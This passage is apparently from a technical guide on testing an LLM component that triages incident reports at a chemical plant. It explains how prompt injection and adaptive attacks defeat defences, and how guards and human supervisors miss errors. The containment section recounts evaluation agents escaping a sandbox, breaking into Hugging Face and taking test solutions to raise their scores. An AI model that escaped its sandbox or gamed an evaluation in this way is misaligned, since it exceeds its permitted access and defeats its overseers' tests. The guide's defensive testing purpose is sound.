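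Jensen and colleagues don't say how much consistency is enough, and they have no human answers for comparison. Experts might also change their answers if asked the same question five times. Two of the researchers wrote all the scenarios, in English, and the models had to choose from a fixed list after a single prompt. The results also apply to models, not deployed products.

Instability can also be useful, because the plant could send a report to a supervisor whenever repeated runs disagree, as with different orders. With DeepSeek, this check would have flagged 78% of the nuclear recommendations, which came from prompts with mixed runs. It would have missed the other 22% if it only looked for disagreement about crossing the nuclear threshold, because they came from prompts on which DeepSeek chose a nuclear option every time.

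## Testing against deliberate attack

The tests so far are designed for incident reports whose writers want a good response, but some writers may not. A contractor who has caused a leak might want the component to answer "no action", and an extortionist might want it to shut down the unit. The failure rate from ordinary tests is little help in predicting how the component will handle their reports, because it applies to reports that resemble the test items, and attackers look for reports that don't.

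Suppose the component responds too mildly to one serious report in 1,000, and an attacker can try out wordings on a similar system. If his attempts were no better than randomly chosen reports, he would have a 95% chance of causing at least one failure in 3,000 attempts. An attacker who learns from each attempt needs far fewer. Once he finds a wording that works, he can reuse it, and the component may fail on it nearly every time.

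A failure rate measured on typical cases, such as 1 in 1,000, becomes more precise with more test items. An attack test that finds no failures, however, shows only what particular attackers achieved with their tools and time, and no formula turns that into a probability. For example, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a defence that leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. The zero-failure formula would put the leak rate below 0.02% if those attacks were a random sample of all future ones, but they came from one automated attacker, and another might try something different.

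An attack success rate per attempt can be misleading. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust, with about 0.5% of 12,000 attempts succeeding, but participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants do not seem to have been running out of ideas when the competition ended.

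### What the test plan must specify

Most of these attacks are prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that the model is given to process. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that these attacks work because developers put their own instructions and untrusted text in a single prompt, and current models do not enforce a security boundary between the two.

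In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the malicious text himself, for example in an incident report. In indirect prompt injection, he plants it in something the system will read later, such as a web page or an old incident record. A worker could then submit an accurate report and get a manipulated response without seeing the planted text.

A test result means little unless the plan states whom the testers were imitating and what they were allowed to do.

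| The plan must state | Example for the plant |
|---|---|
| The attacker's aims | Hide a leak, force an unnecessary shutdown, obtain confidential records |
| The attacker's access | Can submit reports and see responses, knows the defences, cannot change the instructions |
| The entry points | The report, retrieved records of earlier incidents, data returned by other software |
| The effort allowed | Two specialists for two weeks, and 320 automated attempts per scenario |
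| What counts as a breach | Too mild a response to a serious report, an unnecessary shutdown, or confidential data in a message |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model: to its internals, to its outputs with their probabilities, and to its outputs alone. An outsider at the plant would have only the outputs, but the plan should still assume, as security engineers usually do, that he knows how the defences work. One defence, MELON, runs each task a second time without the user's request and compares the two runs. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% when he knew its design.

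The aims determine which outputs the testers have to examine. A component that returns one of five fixed responses can leak very little through them, but its free-text message to the supervisor could include a colleague's medical details from an earlier record. In the study with the 15,000 attacks, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 secrets to protect, and all three eventually leaked every secret. The defence that worked was a filter in ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery. Such a filter suits passwords and account numbers better than medical conditions, which the model could describe in many ways.

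If the system can use tools, for example to send messages or open work orders, an attacker may try to misuse them. In one competition scenario, the attacker tried to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Email assistants do this routinely, so it would not look suspicious in a log. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, count any tool call that the attacker requested and the user did not as a successful attack, even if the call is harmless. They argue that several harmless calls can add up to a harmful action. A model may also refuse an openly malicious instruction because it recognises the harm, but still follow other planted instructions.

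Testers should define a breach before they start, preferably in a form that ordinary code can check. Kurakin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent calls the intended tool with almost exactly the intended arguments. Nasr and colleagues warn that an attack can also fool a model judge, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the competition, most scenarios also required the attack to leave no trace in the agent's final reply. That condition would make the definition too narrow for the plant, where a wrong "no action" is dangerous even if an alert supervisor might notice something odd.

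Each input that contains an attack also needs a matching version without it. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of attacks on agents that browse the web, pairs each attacked page with a clean copy. If the plant's component gives the wrong response to both versions of a report, the attack did not cause the error.

The test must also measure what the system does, not whether the model can recognise an attack. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models and found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an instruction planted in a page, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it.

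### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

The simplest attack test replays a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive attacker, human or automated, sees how each attempt fails and adjusts the next one to match. Researchers have compared the two approaches repeatedly since 2025, and the adaptive attacker nearly always does much better.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Chen and colleagues started from attacks found on live websites and gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) used a smaller budget to revise standard attacks on PIGuard, a program that screens text for prompt injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence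 that works outside the model.

| Target | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | Chen and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | Chen and colleagues |
| PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28.0% | *AutoDojo* |
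| Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% | *Adaptive Evaluation* |

The fixed list also ranked the models incorrectly. It made GPT-5.5 look safer than Claude Sonnet 5 and about as safe as Kimi K2. Under adaptive attack, however, GPT-5.5 failed twice as often as Sonnet 5, and Kimi K2 failed on nearly every task. A plant that used the fixed list to choose its model could have picked one of the weakest.

Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 40.6% of tasks where the attacker's goal was to change the agent's answer, but in only 7.9% of tasks where the goal was to make the agent change something in its environment. The plant's component only gives answers, so the higher figure is more relevant.

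An attacker at the plant could hardly send 64 strange reports unnoticed, but he could practise on another system that uses the same model, or even on a different model. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 and ran them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so attacks that broke weak models are a poor test of a strong one.

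Results from adaptive attacks also depend on the attacker. PIGuard's figure was 28.0% in *AutoDojo* and 71% in the study by Nasr and colleagues, who used a different attack and a different model behind the detector. Kurakin and colleagues varied the attacker's strength. Their attacker was a group of 16 LLM-based agents that shared notes and made a total of 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt.

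| Target | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 attempts | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted the weaker attacker in every scenario, but the stronger attacker broke a third of them, so testing with only the weaker attacker would have missed these failures. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the stronger attacker in 35% of scenarios when the attacker started with no stored strategies. This fell to 5% when the attacker could save each successful strategy for later scenarios.

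These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product. The Google DeepMind researchers switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, and most of the attackers' goals were harmless. In a smaller test with those defences on and a different attacker, the attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The abstract's claim that a capable attacker can "reliably trick" even models previously considered robust is true of the Flash models but too strong for Gemini 4 Argon.

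Progent is the exception in the first table. It enforces rules on the agent's actions from outside the model, so an attacker who persuades the model must still get past those rules. *AutoDojo* also found that, of the five defences that stopped almost all fixed attacks, only Progent held against adaptive ones. However, in a workplace chat application, it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 47.5% to 20.8%. The adaptive attack was hand-made, and the researchers call the contrast with other defences "suggestive, not conclusive".

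A failed attack may only show that the attack was weak. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way to train models against prompt injection, tried an existing automated attacker on its own defence. In most configurations, the attacker never received any signal of progress to learn from, so the paper makes no claim about adaptive attacks. The plant's testers can guard against this mistake by first running their attack on an unprotected version of the system. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the real system is not evidence that the protections work.

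### Why fixed lists are still useful

Fixed lists are still useful, because most people who misuse a system are not experts with an automated attacker. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's government technology agency tests its chatbots against attacks that an average or reasonably knowledgeable user might attempt. Goh and colleagues wrote 1,600 basic prompts and produced another 33,600 by applying attack templates to them. The agency ran the tests on two chatbots before their public release, which gave the developers time to fix the weaknesses it found. Goh and colleagues add that a chatbot with a perfect score may still carry risk.

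At three seconds per call, the plant could run 1,600 attacks in 80 minutes and repeat them after every change. Because the attacks stay the same, the engineers can see whether a new version is better or worse than the last. Adaptive tests are much harder to compare, because most researchers do not release their adaptive attackers for fear of misuse, as Kurakin and colleagues note, and because two runs of the same attacker may take different paths.

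A list of attacks also gives a fair picture of current abuse if it comes from real attacks. Of the 38,675 attacks in *BrowseSafe++*, 32,187 appeared on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They succeeded against seven agents in only 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. This is good evidence of how those agents would have handled the attacks they met that year, but weak evidence of how they would handle an attacker who has chosen the plant as his target.

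The plant can therefore use the fixed list as an entry test. A component that fails it isn't ready to be tested by specialists, whose time is expensive. The engineers should also hide part of the list from whoever writes the defences, and add to the list every attack that succeeds in later tests.

People should still attack the system by hand. Nasr and colleagues organised a competition with more than 500 participants. Their automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. Automated attackers have improved since then. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their own automated attacker, which they did not try on Claude, still broke every Gemini model they tested in at least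 a third of the scenarios.

### What carries over from penetration testing

Companies have long paid specialists to break into their computer systems, a practice called penetration testing. The specialists agree on the scope and duration in writing, try to get in, and report what they found and how serious it is. Much of this also applies to attack tests on AI systems, often called red teaming, for which ISO/IEC 42119-7 gives guidance. As in penetration testing, the plant needs a written agreement and testers who are independent of the developers. It also needs an ordinary penetration test of the reporting form, the database and the other software around the model.

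SQL injection and prompt injection differ mainly in how they can be fixed. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a form and a badly written program passes it to the database as a command. Programmers fix this by keeping data and commands separate, which stops the attack however it is worded. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) reports David C's warning that defenders may never fully fix prompt injection this way, and his advice to limit the damage it can do.

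If a tester gets the plant's component to answer "no action" to a chlorine leak, the engineers might add an instruction telling it not to obey text like the tester's. The old attack may then fail while a slightly different one succeeds. Training on known attacks has the same weakness. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences built this way, and their adaptive attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against each.

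After repairing a conventional component, testers can often repeat the old attack and close the finding if it fails. After a repair to the LLM component, they have to search for working attacks again, with at least as much effort as the first time. They should also run the old attack several times, because a single failure may be chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed. For the same reason, the plant shouldn't dismiss a breach just because the testers could produce it only once.

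A repair outside the model is easier to verify. For example, no wording of a report can get around the rule that the component may raise the level of response but never lower it. That rule doesn't help with reports that no detector covers. For those, the plant depends on people and on the result of the search.

### Containing the test

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test was supposed to help prevent this kind of harm. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that normally stop dangerous activity, so that it could measure the models' full ability. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems, with network access only for installing software. They got out and obtained solutions to the test from Hugging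 Face.

Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring* summarises Hugging Face's investigation, which counted about 17,600 actions over several days. According to Hugging Face, the models accessed no customer content except the test solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently in August 2026. It reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. Nobody had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face; on either account, they were trying to get a better score.

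OpenAI's technical report and outside commentators point to several failures of containment.

- The agents were separated from each other and from the internet, but they could all reach a shared service that had a network connection. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this a classic isolation failure. That service had a flaw nobody knew about, so keeping it up to date would not have been enough.
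- There had been warnings. According to OpenAI, agents had used the service to communicate in May and had caused an outage in early July.
- Monitoring was too weak. A security expert told The Stack that proper monitoring would have raised an alarm the moment an agent got out. OpenAI's report says that the safeguards it uses in its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, but the evaluation ran without them.
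- Some tasks were very difficult and gave the agents no safe way to stop, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses as part of the explanation.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic found evidence after the OpenAI incident that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the evaluations had been misconfigured and that the models had reached three organisations.

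Testers have good reason to switch off safeguards when measuring what a model can do, because otherwise the result reflects the safeguards. But the sandbox must then also prevent the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. OpenAI concluded that its controls have to be robust and independent of one another. It paused work that could run code or reach the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* lists the stricter rules that followed, including network isolation and continuous security testing.

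The plant's component is far less dangerous, since it only reads reports and recommends a response. But an automated attacker that tests it is an agent in its own right, and a test system connected to the real siren could evacuate the site by mistake. The plant should therefore write safety requirements for the test environment and check them before the first attack:

- The test system has no connection to the real siren, control system or email, and someone has tried to get out of it and failed.
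- All records, names and passwords in it are invented. Chen and colleagues did the same for their agents' private data, and reset the environment before every attempt.
- The automated attacker can submit reports, read the responses and keep notes, but cannot use any other tool.
- Monitoring runs outside the test system and alerts a named person who can stop the test at once.
- Any unexpected connection or message between agents stops the test until someone has explained it.
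- The test plan lists whom to call if something reaches another organisation.

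## Testing the whole system with its safeguards and its users

Even if the plant's component has passed every test so far, the system around it can still fail. When a worker submits a report, software looks up earlier incidents at the same pump, adds them to the prompt and sends the prompt to the model. More code reads the reply, a guard checks it, and a supervisor sees the result on a screen. Integration tests run reports through this whole chain, from the reporting form to the supervisor.

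The engineers need to record each part's output as well as the final result. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, illustrate this with a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. After GPT-4 revised its plans using the errors an external checker had found, 88 were valid. A team that recorded only the final result of 88 would not know how much of it depended on the checker.

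### Causing faults on purpose

Most parts of the chain work normally during a short test, so testers have to make them fail. This is called fault injection.

| Fault | How to cause it | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document | Delete the record of the last leak at pump 4 | Respond to the report alone and tell the supervisor that the search found nothing |
| Wrong document | Return the record for pump 14 | Give the same response as without a record |
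| Timeout | Hold back the model's reply for a minute | Pass the report to the supervisor after 30 seconds, with a sound |
| Malformed output | Cut the reply off, or name two responses in it | Treat the reply as unreadable, never as "no action" |
| Refusal | Replace the reply with a polite refusal | Pass the report to the supervisor |
| Tool error | Have the work-order program report success without opening an order | Detect that the order doesn't exist |
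| Guard failure | Switch the guard off | Stop showing the component's responses |

A refusal is a realistic fault, as the Talk2Drive study showed, and a report about toxic gas might well provoke one.

Ordinary code handles timeouts, unreadable replies and refusals, so the engineers can read that code and test each path conventionally. But a missing or wrong document changes the prompt, so they have to rerun the serious reports without their records and count the failures.

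Published results can omit this case. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes CORA, a system that searches medical texts before it answers questions about skin diseases. CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient for only 2,207 of 4,855 exam questions, and the comparison with the models alone covers only those questions. The plant can't leave out the reports for which its search finds nothing.

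Retries also need a time limit. One attempt and two retries of 30 seconds each take 90 seconds of the five minutes the supervisor has to decide. The engineers should also send 30 reports within two minutes, because a real leak could produce such a burst, and the system is most likely to be slow during one. When the service recovers from an outage, it must not present an hour-old "evacuate" as new.

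### A gate in front of a robot

A guard can be a validator, which approves or rejects an output before anyone uses it, a filter, which changes an action as the system carries it out, or a monitor, which watches the action and hands control to a fallback when something goes wrong. Samani and Atkeson point out that a filter blocks only the violations its model can predict, and that a monitor has to switch early enough for the fallback to help. The plant should therefore test its guard with hazards the guard's designers did not list, and measure how long the switch to the fallback takes.

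Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, present a guard called SafeGate for robots that take commands in ordinary language. It works in six stages:

1. An LLM reads the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the person and the robot's limits. It lists possible hazards and missing information, and labels each hazard's severity and whether the robot can prevent it.
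2. The system matches each hazard to a template in a hand-written library based on ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots. The template states the conditions that prevent the hazard.
3. A gate made of fixed rules authorises the command, rejects it or defers it to a person.
4. For an authorised command, the system combines the conditions from the templates into a safety contract.
5. A checker simulates the robot's plan step by step and compares it with the contract.
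6. A monitor checks the contract before and after each real action, and halts the robot at the first violation.

The gate rejects a command, such as throwing a knife at someone, if it carries a severe hazard that the robot can't prevent. It defers if nobody knows whether a severe hazard is preventable, if a hazard has no template, if critical information is missing, or if the LLM's assessment of a critical hazard is uncertain. Otherwise, it authorises the command.

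Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 synthetic commands, some safe, some unsafe and some ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with two existing guards, SELP and RoboGuard, and with two LLMs that judged the commands directly. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o.

| Method | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
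| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

The first two columns need to be read together because a guard that blocked every command would also accept no unsafe ones. SafeGate's advantage over GPT-4o on its own is that it accepts far more safe commands. GPT-4o on its own was much better at asking for help with ambiguous commands, and the researchers agree that SafeGate's deferrals need further work.

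SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands. By the zero-failure formula, this rules out an acceptance rate above about 3%, but only for commands like those tested. In a simulator, SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. The tests on a real robot produced only qualitative results.

The fixed rules guarantee only that the same labels always lead to the same decision, and an LLM supplies those labels. If the LLM overlooks a hazard, no rule applies and the gate authorises the command. Stages 5 and 6 don't catch the omission either, because the contract contains conditions only for the hazards that the LLM found.

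A guard like this would also need a different fallback at the plant. Halting a robot usually leaves it in a safe state, but the plant's system can't make a chlorine leak safe by stopping. When the guard blocks a response, the report has to go to a person. If the guard wrongly blocked the responses to 7% of the 5,000 reports a year, supervisors would receive about one extra report a day, which they could probably handle.

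Few systems of this kind have reached regular use. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of LLMs for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Four had pilot-level evidence, and none reported sustained operational deployment. The review rates three studies as near-term, 63 as research only and none as ready for industry now. It recommends trials in which the LLM cleans up the names of data points, answers operators' questions from manuals or explains what a conventional controller is doing. Safety standards push the plant towards confining the LLM in a similar way.

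### Why failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the component responds too mildly to 1% of serious reports. To test the guard by itself, the engineers pair 1,000 serious reports with a deliberately wrong "no action", and the guard misses 5% of them. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that the system fails on 0.05% of serious reports. That is correct only if the guard does as well on the reports that defeat the component as on the others. The general formula is

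P(system fails) = P(component fails) × P(guard misses, given that the component fails)

The same 1,000 reports could produce these results:

| | Component right | Component wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard would catch the error | 944 | 6 | 950 |
| Guard would miss it | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Total | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |

The guard still misses 5% overall, but it misses four of the ten reports on which the component fails. The system therefore fails on 1% × 40% = 0.4% of reports, eight times the estimate. The 46 other misses do no harm, because the component responded correctly to those reports. If the engineers knew only the two separate rates, they could conclude only that the combined rate was between 0 and 1%.

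A guard tends to miss the same reports as the component, such as the one about burning eyes that never mentions chlorine, because those reports are hard for both. The problem is worse when a model checks its own work. In the experiment with the blocks, GPT-4 judged plans it had written itself and accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. A symbolic checker programmed with the rules of the task would have rejected all 45. GPT-4 is an old model, but Samani and Atkeson warn that LLMs can make similar errors whenever they share a model, training data or context.

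Using models from different companies can reduce the overlap. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had LLMs revise each other's medical advice. Teams of models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own work or that of another model from the same company. The benefit depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and some combinations did worse than the best model alone.

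Shared equipment creates dependence too. If the component and the guard use the same network, one broken cable stops both, and the accident that causes the leak may also break the cable.

The engineers could measure the 40% directly by collecting reports on which the component fails, but a good component fails on very few. The test with 473 serious reports allows only one failure. They can add failures from development, the wording tests and the attack tests, although these may be easier or harder for the guard than failures in use. They can instead test the assembled system and count only the errors that get past both parts. To show a combined failure rate below 0.05%, they would need 5,990 serious reports without a failure. The plant has far fewer, so it shouldn't claim such a rate.

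### A good component does not ensure good decisions

The last safeguard is the supervisor, who can also ignore a correct response. Most of the evidence on how people use an LLM's advice comes from medicine.

Wu and colleagues built their test from 100 cases in which general physicians had asked specialists for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm. Then 101 physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The order varied between physicians. The score penalised both harmful actions and omissions, with larger penalties for more severe harm.

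Physicians with access to AI scored higher than physicians without it, but lower than leading models alone. Their conversations with GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.8 exchanges, and some physicians never used it. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often made an appropriate recommendation that the physician left out of the plan. If the physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 did in those conversations.

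The scoring probably accounts for part of this gap. An automated grader often counted an action as omitted if the plan implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy physician may not write down. The comparison between physicians with and without access to AI is stronger evidence, because physicians were randomly assigned access for each case. The gap was larger between physicians who used AI and those who didn't, but physicians who choose to use it may differ in other ways. The plant should likewise compare supervisors by the condition it assigned them to.

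Other trials show that a model's score is a poor guide to how well people perform with it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which GPT-4 on its own diagnosed well, but giving physicians access to it did not significantly improve their performance. In a later trial on managing patients, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

People can also do better than the system they use. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), participants who answered questions with the help of a program that searches documents outperformed the program alone with every model tested. The plant therefore has to test supervisors both with and without the system, because it can't assume that they will raise or lower the system's performance by a fixed amount.

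### Do operators catch errors?

An average improvement can hide new errors. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions and could change each answer after seeing CORA's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

To see how well people judge advice, testers have to look only at cases where following or ignoring it changes the result. Chanda and colleagues use two measures for this:

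- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong adopted the system's correct answer. It was 64.3%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was right kept their answer although the system gave a wrong one. It was 64.6%.

Self-reliance depended heavily on whether physicians thought the sources supported CORA's wrong answer. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and nobody randomly assigned the sources, so physicians who already doubted themselves may have been more likely to see support. But the difference is large enough that the plant should test errors with and without a convincing earlier incident attached.

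Harmful changes can look rare when they are counted as a share of all answers. They made up only 3% of all answers in this study, but when physicians were right and CORA was wrong, the physicians gave up their right answer in 35% of cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports that experts replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments. That is about 7%, again as a share of all assessments, and advice led to only 29 corrections. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent but seemed to make them more severe, so the plant should run its test with the five-minute limit in place.

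Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as "no action" for a leak. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. The plant can test for errors of omission by making the system lose a report of a smell while a worker phones the supervisor about the same smell.

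Testers can plant errors in the system's answers, which is more efficient than waiting for natural ones. The system was wrong and the physician right in only 48 of CORA's 736 cases. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

The plant's pass criterion limits critical failures to 1%, on the assumption that detectors or colleagues would catch four out of five. Where no detector helps, supervisors have to do most of the catching. To check the assumption, the engineers could run a simulated shift with 50 planted errors and require supervisors to miss no more than five. If the errors were independent, a group that catches only 80% would pass less than 5% of the time.

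The errors aren't quite independent, because one supervisor may miss several. If ten supervisors each see five errors and the intraclass correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, and the 50 errors give only as much information as about 28 independent ones. The engineers would then need about 90 errors to match 50 independent ones, preferably spread across more supervisors.

The planted errors should come from the component's recorded failures, because an error like "no action" in reply to an explosion is too easy to catch. Most of the other responses must be correct, and the engineers should also count how often supervisors override the correct ones. For the free-text messages, they could add the two measures in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026): how often people correctly judge whether an answer is right, and how often their feedback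 on a wrong answer leads to a right one.

Supervisors will probably do better in the exercise than at work, because they soon learn to expect errors in an exercise. At work, the 20 serious reports a year would produce one critical failure every five years on average at the 1% limit, and it is hard to stay alert for that long. The engineers can reduce this difference by spreading the errors over several weeks of drills and not saying how many there are, but they must never plant one in a live report.

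The screen's design can also change the result. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it, and explanations help only when checking the answer is easier than solving the task alone. CORA's physicians decided first, so people who see the advice immediately may rely on it even more when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so the plant should repeat the exercise after a screen redesign.

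### Systems that act over many steps

The plant might later replace the component with an agent that reads a report, checks who is on site, opens a work order and messages the crew. Scoring only the result would miss the error if the agent sent the crew to the wrong pump and then corrected itself. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton propose 12 measures of reliability, in four groups, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench.

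| Group | What it measures | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the result, the actions and the cost stay the same over five runs | Results varied for every model, and agents chose similar actions in a different order |
| Robustness | How much accuracy falls with faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rewording hurt many |
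| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | The match improved in recent models, but the separation didn't improve on GAIA |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the result is | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

For each task, the consistency of the result is

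(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs or in none scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. The measure therefore rewards agents that always fail on the same tasks, which engineers can find and exclude. Five runs make the score somewhat generous, because an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

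Robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. For the fault test, the researchers made calls fail with a probability of 20%. An agent that succeeds on half its tasks both with and without faults scores a perfect 1, so the ratio means little without the normal accuracy.

The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

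where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. One severe violation in 100 tasks gives 0.99, and so do four mild ones. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score so that an average can't hide rare disasters, but this example shows that the safety score can hide them too. The plant should count severe violations separately.

Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a task. The paper argues that reliability should be measured separately because current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, though it accepts that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly reliable.

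Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, so their results can't represent all agents. They also relied on a model to score violations. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, almost all the agents looked more predictable. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and right appears overconfident.

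Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone. Its value as an assistant depends on the person catching its mistakes, but CORA's physicians often followed wrong answers that appeared to have support. The comment also says that most agents can't tell which tasks they will fail. The plant therefore can't rely on an agent to call a supervisor when it needs one, and should set fixed points at which the agent must wait for approval.

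*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on their surroundings. At the plant, a supervisor could tell the agent to stop after it has opened the work order but before it has messaged the crew. The testers would then check that the agent stops, that the screen shows which steps it has completed, and that the supervisor can cancel the order.

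## What AI laws, standards and official guidance ask for

The plant's engineers chose their tests based on the hazards. They also need to know which tests a law or an official document requires, because an inspector, an insurer or a court may ask. For each document, it matters whether it is binding, whether it covers the model or the whole application (these documents' usual term for an LLM-based system), and whether it mentions prompt variation, option order or repeat runs.

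### Which documents are binding

The EU AI Act is binding law throughout the European Union. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The article adds some detail on each:

- The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use.
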